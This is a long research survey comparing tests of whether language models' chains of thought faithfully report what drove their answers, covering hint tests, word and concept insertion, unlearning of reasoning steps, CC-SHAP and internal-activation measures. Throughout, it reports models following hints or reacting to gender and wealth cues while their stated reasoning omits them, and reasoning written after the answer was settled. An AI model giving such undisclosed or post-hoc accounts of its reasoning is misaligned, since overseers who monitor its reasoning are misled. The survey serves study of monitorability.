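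Faithfulness scores are hard to compare between models because each score covers only the runs in which the model followed a hint. Qwen3.5-27B followed hints in 44.6% of runs and acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of those. Seed-1.6-Flash followed hints in 22.4% of runs and acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those. Multiplying the share followed by the share not acknowledged gives about 14% of runs with an undisclosed influence for both models. This figure is approximate because the acknowledgement rates leave out the reordering hint. Someone worried about hidden influences would therefore have little reason to prefer Qwen, despite its much higher faithfulness score.

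In August 2026, researchers repeated the six hints on thirty models, including ten Claude models, and found that all of them still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones, particularly when the hint was wrong. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, have described hint tests as uninformative for recent Claude models because these models hardly use the hints any more, which seems to be an overstatement. Many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so their acknowledgement rates are not directly comparable with those of older models.

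All thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from the test's design. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model was wrong without it, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without using the hint. When the researchers dropped every question that a model answered correctly in any of five attempts without a hint, the median gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model. The figures for correct hints are often based on only a few dozen questions per model, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

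Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a much larger gap on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but fewer than 2% of helpful hints. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, which suggests that the hint affected its reasoning even when R1 didn't mention it. The gap may arise because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to justify the switch in writing, whereas ordinary reasoning can support the answer a correct hint leads to. If so, tests like Young's, which use only wrong hints, will overstate how often models disclose correct ones.

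A hint test examines only one influence on the reasoning, which the researcher already knows about. To test whether omitting a hint only means that the stated reasoning is incomplete, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses that follow the hint also mentions it. With the professor hint, faithful@k reached nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b-it at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. It barely rose for any model when the hint was a black square or a metadata tag.

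They take a rise in faithful@k as a sign of incompleteness. But faithful@k will rise with k whenever the chance of a mention is above zero. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The result shows that gemma can mention the professor, but someone monitoring the model normally sees one response, so the relevant figure for them is still the rate at k = 1.

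### Inserting a word

A planted hint points at an answer, but most real influences on a model are less conspicuous. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted ordinary words instead. In one of their tasks, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The premise in their example describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral". When they insert "blue" before "suit", it answers "contradiction" and explains that "A man is not a tall person." The word "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it, so the explanation counts as unfaithful.

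They trained a second model to propose insertions and tried four candidates at each of four positions. For comparison, they tried random adjectives and adverbs. Their score is the share of all test questions for which they found an insertion that changed the answer and went unmentioned. The highest shares were 37% on the premise-and-hypothesis task and 59% on common-sense questions.

These percentages partly measure how hard the researchers searched. For the model with the 37% score, random words alone exposed unfaithful explanations on 20% of questions, and the trained editor exposed them on 27%. Trying more words would presumably have exposed more. Atanasova and colleagues say that the total is not an estimate of overall unfaithfulness. They acknowledge that an inserted word may only shift the model's attention, but expect such cases to be rare.

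A model can pass this test by repeating the entire prompt as its explanation. The repetition always includes the inserted word, so the unfaithfulness score is 0%, but the reader doesn't learn which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

They also measured the size of each word's effect. An insertion that moves an option from 49% to 51% can change the model's top answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger. Siegel and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the options:

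TVD = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

With two options, a shift from 49% to 51% gives a distance of 0.02, and a shift from 1% to 49% gives 0.48. In one of the paper's examples, inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifts the model's prediction towards the horses not being scrawny, with a distance of 0.7, and the explanation cites the inserted word.

Their score, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (coded as 1 or 0). The correlation is undefined for a model that always mentions the inserted word, because its mentions don't vary. A model that mentions words at random, however often, has an expected score of zero.

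The two scores can rank the same explanations differently. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers to ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, it left out 24% of the insertions that had changed its answer, compared with 29% on the premise-and-hypothesis task. By the original test, the ECQA explanations were more faithful. But their correlation was lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.411. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, including words that had made no difference to the answer.

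### Short explanations and rare effects

The correlation has a problem with length too, because it favours short explanations when few insertions change the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found this in a follow-up on 75 models, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. On one task, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer.

Their simplified score, the phi-CCT, records only whether the answer changed, so it does not need the model's probabilities. It can be written in terms of three quantities. TPR is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention, FPR is the share of the other insertions that they mention, and k is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others:

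phi-CCT = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)].

Suppose a model's concise explanations mention 50% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 5% of those that did not. When told to be comprehensive, it mentions 90% and 45%. The difference is 45 percentage points in both cases. If half of all inserted words change the answer, the two styles score almost the same, 0.50 and 0.48. If only 1.4% do, the concise explanations score 0.23 and the comprehensive ones 0.11. The scores fall even though the mention rates are the same, because unimportant words are now so common that mentions of them dominate the score.

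To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues proposed the F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations of five lengths, plot TPR against FPR for each, and take the area under the outer boundary of the points. The area ranges from 0.5, which a model can reach by mentioning words at random, to 1. In the example above, either style alone would score 0.725, and a model that could produce both on request would score about 0.82.

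Siegel and colleagues found that larger models within each family did better on the F-AUROC, and that every score they tried rose with accuracy on the task. Lanham and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they compared answers with and without reasoning. Siegel and colleagues are cautious about their own trend because they used common-sense tasks. On these tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones that people find convincing, so its explanation can give those reasons and still convince people.

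These tests also check for the inserted word itself, so they fail an explanation that uses a synonym and pass an illogical one that happens to contain the word. A model could raise its correlation by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs if it had some signal of which ones mattered. The explanation can come before or after the answer, because the tests check whether it reports the right influences, not whether the model used it to reach the answer.

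### Changing a whole concept

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts rather than single words. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

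Their method uses a helper model (GPT-4o) to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They sample 50 responses to each version and calculate how much the distribution of answers changes, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They define a concept's causal effect as the average change across its rewrites. The helper model then records how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts.

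One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which is generally incompetent. These are the causal effects and the rates at which explanations treat each concept as a reason:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / cited | GPT-4o: effect / cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
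| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o usually declined to choose between the men, and when its explanations gave a reason, they said the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered a safety habit that the explanations did not disclose. The original hint and word tests would have detected this only if the researcher had thought to insert the men's wealth.

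GPT-3.5's score of 0.72 is less reassuring than it looks. Wealth substantially affected its answers but almost never appeared as a reason, and the correlation is high only because the model's citations of the other two concepts match their effects. Claude's score of 0.45 is weak evidence for a different reason, which is that its three effects all round to 0.03, so the correlation depends on very small differences between them.

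Matton and colleagues can still compute a score because they estimate all the questions together in a statistical model that assumes the questions have similar correlations. For GPT-4o, the three pairs in the table have a correlation of −0.50 on their own, and this pooling appears to raise it to −0.34. The 90% interval for Claude runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

Even the scores for whole datasets are imprecise, because each covers only 30 questions. On the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, and the intervals overlap widely. The method also works less well when concepts are correlated, because after one is removed, the other may still give the model enough information to answer as before. Its most useful output is probably the list of effects and omissions, which shows what an explanation left out.

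### Removing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, start from an objection to corruption tests. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning does not delete the knowledge from the model, which may simply reconstruct it. To find out whether an answer depends on that knowledge, they argue, researchers have to change the weights. Their test, FUR, has four steps:

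1. The model writes its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They train a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely. They use negative preference optimisation, a method for training a model away from a given text, and repeat it five times.
3. They ask the altered copy for an answer with no written reasoning.
4. They start again from the original model for the next sentence. If removing any one of the sentences changes the answer, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

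The training changes only one weight matrix per layer, in a part of the network that earlier research found to act as a memory. It targets nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers because the model otherwise tended to lose its ability to write reasoning. A softer version of the score measures how much probability the original answer loses after a given step is unlearned.

A changed answer means little if the training failed to remove the step or damaged the whole model, so Tutek and colleagues check for both. Efficacy is the proportional fall in the probability of the sentence (averaged over its length):

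E = (p_before − p_after) / p_before.

A fall from 0.20 to 0.12 would be an efficacy of 40%. The goal is not 100%, which would probably damage the model's fluency. Average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% across four small models and four datasets. Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset whose answers stay the same, and it averaged between 95% and 99.5%. In a sample of the altered models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

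Those specificity figures are high for a single step, but a chain of thought has about five steps and passes if removing any one of them changes the answer. If each removal had an independent 5% chance of changing an unrelated answer, about 23% of unrelated answers would change at least once over five removals. The true figure is probably lower, since the same few uncertain answers are likely to change each time. Still, this background rate is sizeable for a test that 22% to 71% of the chains of thought passed.

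FUR applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. The altered copy answers without reasoning, so FUR has to compare its answer with the original model's direct answer. If the original model's direct answer differs from its answer after reasoning, the two may have come from different processes, and a change in the direct answer would reveal little about the written reasoning. FUR therefore excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the answer.

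Tutek and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer may mean that the unlearning failed or that the model had a second route to the same answer, rather than that the reasoning was unfaithful. They are more confident about changed answers. They found a correlation of 0.935 between unlearning efficacy and the pass rate, which they read as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. Stronger unlearning could also change more answers by doing more general damage to the model, although the specificity and MMLU checks limit how much damage there can have been.

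Damage to knowledge related to the target is harder to rule out. Suppose a model identifies the statement that lobsters live in the mountains as false because it remembers the question, and then writes that lobsters are marine animals. Unlearning that sentence might also disturb the memory, since both concern lobsters. The answer would then change, and the explanation would count as faithful even though the model had answered from memory. Testing the model on twenty other questions would probably not reveal the problem, because few if any would be about lobsters.

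Hint tests check whether the chain of thought C reports one known influence of the prompt P on the answer A. The correlational and concept-level tests check whether C reports influences in proportion to their effects. None of these tests changes C, so they cannot establish whether the model used the steps it wrote. FUR does not change C either. It tests whether A depends on knowledge stored in the model's weights and expressed in C, so a chain of thought can pass even if writing it out had no effect on the answer.

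## How much do the tests disagree on the same models and data?

At first, each test was run on different models and questions. Lanham and colleagues used one unnamed model, Turpin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model. If two scores differed, nobody could tell whether the tests or the models caused the difference. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore built the Comparative Consistency Bank, which covers 11 openly available models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task.

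The paper reports running eight existing tests alongside CC-SHAP, but it lists only seven. Five of these, the hint test and the four corruption tests, apply to chains of thought. The other two apply to explanations the model writes after its answer. One is the word-insertion test, and the other turns the explanation into a new prompt and checks whether the model gives the same answer. CC-SHAP has a version for each kind of explanation.

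Tests can disagree about how faithful a model is overall, which models are more faithful, and which individual explanations are faithful. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the rest. For example, two tests might each pass half of a model's explanations but have none of the passing explanations in common.

### How faithful is one model?

On e-SNLI, the premise-and-hypothesis task, LLaMA 2-7b's chains of thought passed the hint test 1% of the time. They passed Paraphrasing 47% of the time, Early Answering 53%, Filler Tokens 57% and Adding Mistakes 58%. Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that almost none of the reasoning was faithful or that most of it was, depending on the test.

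Differences of this kind are the least surprising, because the tests have different pass marks. An exam that 1% of students pass and one that 58% pass may still rank the students in the same order. CC-SHAP scores can't be compared with the other tests' percentages. The order in which each test ranks the models is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

### Which models are more faithful?

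Ten of the 11 models form five pairs, each with a base model and a version trained for chat. These are the e-SNLI scores of each pair, with the base model first:

| Model | Hint test (%) | Early Answering (%) | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b | 1 → 38 | 53 → 27 | −0.02 → 0.09 |
| LLaMA 2-13b | 3 → 35 | 47 → 42 | −0.10 → 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 → 47 | 4 → 32 | −0.11 → 0.18 |
| Falcon-7b | 1 → 18 | 1 → 54 | 0.08 → 0.07 |
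| Falcon-40b | 6 → 21 | 1 → 46 | 0.15 → −0.03 |

Chat training made every model more faithful according to the hint test. Early answering shows that it made Falcon-40b much more faithful and LLaMA 2-7b much less faithful, while CC-SHAP shows the opposite for both. Early answering and CC-SHAP scores changed in the same direction only for Mistral. Two of the changes are too small to matter much (47% to 42%, and 0.08 to 0.07), but two clear contradictions and one clear agreement remain.

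A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of all 11 models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between Early Answering and CC-SHAP on e-SNLI is −0.25, calculated from Parcalabescu and Frank's published scores. With 11 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.4, so the true relationship could be negative, absent or moderately positive. The effective sample is even smaller because the models come from only four families.

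The same calculation for the other tasks, and for two other corruption tests, gives these correlations with Early Answering:

| Task | Adding Mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.88 | −0.95 | −0.25 |
| Disambiguation (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.85 | −0.47 | 0.12 |
| ComVE (which statement defies common sense) | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.31 |
| Causal judgement | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.38 |
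| Logical deduction | 0.92 | −0.61 | −0.09 |

Four of the five correlations with CC-SHAP are negative, but all five are weak, and a single model can change them substantially. On ComVE, leaving out GPT-2 moves the correlation from −0.31 to −0.07. The data rule out strong agreement between CC-SHAP and early answering, but they don't show that the two tests rank models in opposite orders.

Early Answering and Adding Mistakes agree closely on every task, as they did in the original study by Lanham and colleagues, so the scores are not just too noisy to agree. The strongest disagreement in the table is between Early Answering and Paraphrasing, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in the same paper. On two tasks, these tests rank the models in almost exactly opposite orders. GPT-2, which almost never changes its answer, fails Early Answering and passes Paraphrasing. Both pass rates seem to depend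 mainly on how easily a model changes its answer.

The hint test fits neither group. Its correlation with CC-SHAP is 0.48 on e-SNLI and −0.13 on ComVE.

These models were also poor at the tasks. With a chain of thought, their accuracy ranged from 32% to 42% on e-SNLI, where guessing would give 33%, and from 20% to 37% on logical deduction, where guessing would give 20%. The bank shows that the tests can disagree, but most of its evidence comes from models that scored close to chance. The disagreement could be larger or smaller for models that can do the tasks.

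### Which explanations are faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the tests' results on individual explanations. For each model and task, they correlated each explanation's CC-SHAP score with whether it passed another test. They treat correlations above 0.1 as acceptable and above 0.2 as high.

With 100 examples, however, a correlation of 0.1 is only one standard error from zero. If two scores were unrelated, about a third of the correlations would be above 0.1 or below −0.1 by chance.

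For Early Answering, the paper gives legible correlations with CC-SHAP for ten models on four tasks. GPT-2 has none because all its explanations failed. The 40 correlations range from −0.23 to 0.27 and average 0.02. Their typical distance from zero is 0.10, which is what chance alone would produce. An explanation's CC-SHAP score therefore gives almost no information about whether it passes Early Answering.

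CC-SHAP agrees best with the word-insertion test. Of the 55 correlations between the two, 23 are at least 0.10, only five are −0.10 or lower, and the highest is 0.42. The average is tiny, at 0.07, though with 55 correlations that is too far above zero to be chance. This comparison uses explanations written after the answer, so it does not show that the two tests agree on chains of thought.

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated all the tests three times on ComVE with seven of the models. The results of the existing tests varied a lot from run to run because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP varied very little because the input tokens contributed in nearly the same way even when the wording changed. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that CC-SHAP is accurate, because the score does not depend on what the explanation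 says.

### Rescoring the failures of the hint test

Zaman and Srivastava compared tests on newer models by applying both Filler Tokens and FUR to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. For Filler Tokens, they used a single "..." instead of a long row of dots. The version they published in July 2026 also covers two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, but only on two of the three tasks and without FUR.

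Adding up their counts over all tasks and all three hints (the professor's opinion, the metadata tag and the black squares) gives these totals:

| Model | Failed the hint test | Of these, passed Filler Tokens | Of these, passed FUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
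| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | not tested |
| Qwen-3-32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | not tested |

The second number in each of the last two columns is how many texts the test could score. Llama-3-8B often wrote nothing usable after seeing a hint, so its 77% on FUR comes from only 5% of the texts that failed the hint test.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test often labels a chain of thought unfaithful when other tests would label it faithful. This is true of the small Llama models but much less true of Llama-3.3-70B, where Filler Tokens gave the same result as the hint test in 96% of cases.

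The totals also hide how much the agreement between the three tests varies by task, even for a single model. When gemma answered StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) with the professor or metadata hint, 239 texts failed the hint test. None of them passed Filler Tokens, and only four of the 238 that FUR could score passed FUR. On ARC-Easy with the professor hint, 45% of the texts that failed the hint test passed Filler Tokens and 34% passed FUR.

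The first of two problems with treating these percentages as a measure of disagreement is that Zaman and Srivastava did not rescore the texts that had passed the hint test. Without those scores, the published counts don't show how closely the tests agree. Suppose 24% of gemma's texts that fail the hint test pass Filler Tokens. If 24% of those that pass the hint test also pass Filler Tokens, the two tests are unrelated. If 90% do, the tests agree fairly well, despite differing on 24% of the failures.

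The other problem is that a text can hardly ever pass both Filler Tokens and FUR. A text passes Filler Tokens only if removing the reasoning changes the answer, and FUR excludes those cases. In one set of 65 texts from gemma, 27 passed Filler Tokens and FUR could score 38, and the two counts add up to 65. The two pass rates mostly describe different texts, so they do not confirm each other.

If almost none of Llama-3.2-3B's 745 failures pass both tests, about 600 pass one of them, so counting an explanation as faithful when it passes at least one test would mean accepting most of them. But some pass because the answer depended on the written reasoning, and others pass even though it did not.

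The judge could have created some of the conflict by overlooking mentions of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by repeating the rescoring on texts with no hint-related words. The pass rates fell slightly in a few cases, but the overall pattern remained.

### What mediation analysis adds

Zaman and Srivastava measured how much hints influenced answers directly and how much they did so through the written reasoning. They used only reasoning that did not mention the hint, all of which fails the hint test. The professor hint influenced the three small models' answers through the reasoning on every task, but the other hints' effects were less consistent. The metadata tag, which states the answer outright, mostly influenced answers directly, while the black squares mostly influenced them through the reasoning. Nearly all the reasoning in both cases fails the hint test, so the test does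 not distinguish models whose answers depend on their written reasoning from models whose answers do not.

The professor hint had a mediated effect on Llama-3.3-70B in both of its tasks. For Qwen-3-32B, the professor hint had a clear mediated effect on StrategyQA, but the metadata tag had a negative mediated effect on both tasks. The reasoning Qwen wrote with the tag present made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning of such models may suppress a hint. If so, a model can follow the hint even though its written reasoning makes the hinted answer less likely, which is a more serious failure than leaving the hint out of the reasoning.

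These effects are averages over many texts. A positive average shows that some of the reasoning influenced the answer, but it doesn't identify which texts had that influence or show that the hint test's result for any particular text is wrong.

### Measures that look inside the model

Researchers have more recently compared measures based on a model's internal activity. One might expect these to agree better, since they are closer to the process a faithful explanation should describe.

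Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model settles on its answer with when its written reasoning states that answer. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at any layer into probabilities for the next word. After each reasoning step, they recorded whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% and whether the text had stated it yet. Their alignment score is the share of steps where both or neither were true. It averaged 62% across nine models and seven benchmarks.

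They then compared this score with an early-commitment rate derived from the same internal probabilities. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.05. With that many combinations, the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.3, so a strong relationship is unlikely. Li and colleagues conclude that their score contains information about timing that early answering would miss. However, they calculated the early-commitment rate without cutting the reasoning short, so it is related to the early-answering test but not the same.

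Li and colleagues did find agreement between internal measurements and a corruption test at the level of single steps. Their most common kind of mismatch was a step that the model wrote after it had apparently settled on its answer, and its internal probability barely moved during that step. If such steps don't affect the answer, corrupting them shouldn't lower accuracy. In 1,733 cases, they replaced one of these steps with text from the reasoning on another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one by 2.1.

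The contrast was in the expected direction but small, because most single steps mattered little. It did not hold on a symbolic logic benchmark, where replacing the supposedly idle steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The internal measurement and the corruption test therefore gave opposite results on the task whose steps depended most on one another.

Li and colleagues also had three judge models classify mismatches from the text alone. The judges agreed well with one another, but they put 82% of the cases into a category that made up only 1.4% of all the mismatches that internal measurements detected. All three read the same text and lacked the same internal information. Close agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right if they are likely to make the same mistakes.

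Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared two kinds of internal measure on five models and four datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They recorded which features were active when the model answered directly and which were active when it answered after a chain of thought.

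Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activity. It resembles CC-SHAP but compares internal features rather than the contributions of input tokens. Their causal score measures how much the probability of the answer falls when they remove the features that the two cases share. If the alignment score were a good guide to what drives the answer, removing the shared features would lower this probability most where alignment is highest.

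Wang and colleagues found that a case's causal score barely predicted its alignment score. When they split the cases at the median of each score, 53% of those with an above-median causal score also had above-median alignment, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The relationship was stronger in the late layers of most models and sometimes negative in the early layers.

This result is more striking than the weak correlation between CC-SHAP and early answering. Those two methods differ in almost every respect, whereas Wang and colleagues calculated both of their scores from the same features, models and questions. Their measure of similarity and their measure of causal influence disagreed even though both were based on the model's internals.

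### Disagreement within a single test

Even the results of one test depend on choices that researchers often mention only in passing. Young's hint test gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% under three ways of classifying the same texts, and the ranking of the models changed with the method.

Two sets of labels can have similar totals but disagree about individual texts. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 texts by hand and compared their labels with those of their judge, an openly available model called gpt-oss-20b. Judging by the error rates they report, they found an acknowledgement in 16 texts and the judge found one in 14, but only five of these were the same texts. By their labels, the judge was therefore wrong about nine of the 14 texts in which it found an acknowledgement.

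The reported overall agreement is 80%. A judge that never found an acknowledgement would have scored 84%, because 84 of the 100 texts had none.

GPT-4o reported an acknowledgement in only five of the same 100 texts, and four of those were correct. The rate for this sample is therefore 5%, 14% or 16%, depending on whether the human readers or one of the two models classified the texts. GPT-4o was more accurate than gpt-oss-20b on individual texts, but its overall rate was further from the human readers' rate.

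The number of attempts also changes the result. Llama-3.3-70B and gemma mostly fail the hint test when they have one attempt. With the professor hint, however, their faithful@k (the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint) was above 80% on every task at k = 32. For Qwen-3-32B, faithful@k also rose with k for the metadata and black-square hints, while it stayed nearly flat for most of the other models.

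Zaman and Srivastava argue that if models mentioned hints at random, faithful@k should grow in a similar way for every hint, so they see the difference between hints as evidence that these curves measure something real. But different base rates are enough to produce very different curves. On ARC-Easy, gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of the cases where it followed the hint, and the metadata tag in 0.4%. If responses were independent, those rates alone would give a faithful@k of about 95% for the professor hint and 7% for the metadata hint at k = 16.

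## Why can two tests give opposite verdicts on one model?

Two tests can give opposite verdicts on one model because they measure different properties. The model may have one property and lack the other, in which case both results are right. Tests can also disagree because at least one of them measures its property badly. More careful testing can correct a bad measurement, but tests of different properties may still disagree.

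### Three properties that can come apart

Jia and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient if the reasoning settles the answer (low H(A | C)), and complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning gives (I(P; A | C) near zero). It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. A transcript alone cannot establish necessity, because someone has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

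In the triangle problem, the model that retrieves the perimeter from memory and then writes a correct derivation has a chain of thought that is sufficient and complete but not necessary.

Now suppose that some prompts ask for the perimeter in centimetres and others in millimetres. The model's reasoning always ends at 30 cm, and any conversion to millimetres happens only in the answer. Changing the 30 in the reasoning would change the answer, so the reasoning is necessary. But a reader who hasn't seen the prompt can't tell whether the answer will be 30 or 300, so the reasoning is neither sufficient nor complete.

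Completeness does not guarantee sufficiency either. A model might write that two options are equally good and then pick one at random. Someone who had read the reasoning could not predict the choice any better by also reading the prompt, so the reasoning is complete. It is not sufficient, because it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent. With their definitions, however, one implication does hold:

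I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C).

If the reasoning leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt has none left to remove, so perfect sufficiency implies completeness. In practice, reasoning can score as sufficient but be incomplete, because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model. Suppose the reasoning arrives at 30 cm, but the model answers 32 because of a false sum in the prompt. The reference model reads the reasoning and confidently predicts 30. Its uncertainty is low, so the reasoning scores as sufficient, even though it is incomplete because the prompt influenced the answer directly.

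### Which property does each test come nearest to?

| Test | Nearest property | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering, Filler Tokens | Necessity | Whether the answer changes without some or all of the reasoning |
| Adding Mistakes | Necessity | Whether the answer changes after an error in the reasoning |
| FUR | Necessity | Whether the answer depends on knowledge that the reasoning expresses |
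| Hint and word-insertion tests | Completeness | Whether the text mentions one known influence |
| Explanation turned into a new prompt | Sufficiency | Whether the explanation alone leads the model to the same answer |
| Paraphrasing | None directly | Whether the answer stays the same under a new wording |
| CC-SHAP | None | Whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same prompt tokens |

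Hint tests correspond only loosely to completeness. A model fails the test if it doesn't mention the hint, even when the hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning and that reasoning is complete in the technical sense. The test measures whether the model discloses the hint, and disclosure is not one of the three properties.

CC-SHAP does not test sufficiency, completeness or necessity. A test of sufficiency or completeness has to measure how uncertain the answer remains given the reasoning, and a test of necessity has to change the reasoning. CC-SHAP does neither, so a model can score high on it even if its reasoning is unnecessary, incomplete or both.

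Even tests of the same property can disagree, because "necessity" covers two questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small Gemma and Qwen models on four tasks with two possible answers. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and, in separate tests, replaced the reasoning with "..." or added a mistake to it that implied the opposite answer.

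Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, and both exceptions were on a task about sports. Another task, Anachronisms, asks whether a statement about a historical event mixes up periods. On that task, the misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers for every model. The models did not need their own reasoning there, but they often followed bad reasoning when they received it. Their reasoning would count as unnecessary under a removal test and influential under a substitution test, and both verdicts would be correct. In the Comparative Consistency Bank, Early Answering and Adding Mistakes ranked the models in similar but not identical orders, so the two properties often go together, but not always.

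### Four constructed cases

Four imaginary models show what each test should find when it works as intended.

- The quick solver works out the perimeter internally before it writes anything, then describes its steps accurately.
- The steered model cannot answer without its reasoning. A professor's suggestion in the prompt biases that reasoning, which never mentions the professor.
- The written calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers and relies on the partial products in its text.
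- The fixed model always chooses option A, whatever the question or the reasoning.

| | Quick solver | Steered model | Written calculator | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning faithful? | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Early Answering | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail (0%) |
| Adding Mistakes | Fail if the model keeps its own answer | Pass | Pass | Fail (0%) |
| Paraphrasing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (100%) |
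| Hint test | No score | Fail | No score | No score |
| FUR | Probably pass | No score | No score | Fail |
| CC-SHAP | Probably high | Unclear | Unclear | Arbitrary |

Early Answering gives the quick solver and the fixed model the same verdict, although only the quick solver's explanation is accurate. A larger sample or a better cutting rule would not distinguish them, because neither model's answer depends on its text. CC-SHAP may score the quick solver highly, since the same two numbers determine both its answer and its explanation, in which case the two tests would disagree without either being wrong.

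FUR gives no score when a model's answer changes with reasoning, which rules out most answers from the steered model and the written calculator. CC-SHAP's score is hard to predict for both. If CC-SHAP traces the answer the model gives without reasoning, as the printed examples suggest, it compares the written calculator's explanation with a guess. The steered model could score highly because the professor's suggestion influences both its answer and its explanation.

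GPT-2 comes close to the fixed model, whose answer never changes. On the three tasks in Parcalabescu and Frank's main results, it scored 0% on Early Answering, 0% or 1% on Adding Mistakes, and 98% to 100% on Paraphrasing. It also scored 99% or 100% on their version of the hint test, which fails an explanation only if the hint changes the answer. Later hint tests count only the cases where the answer changed, so they could not score a truly fixed model.

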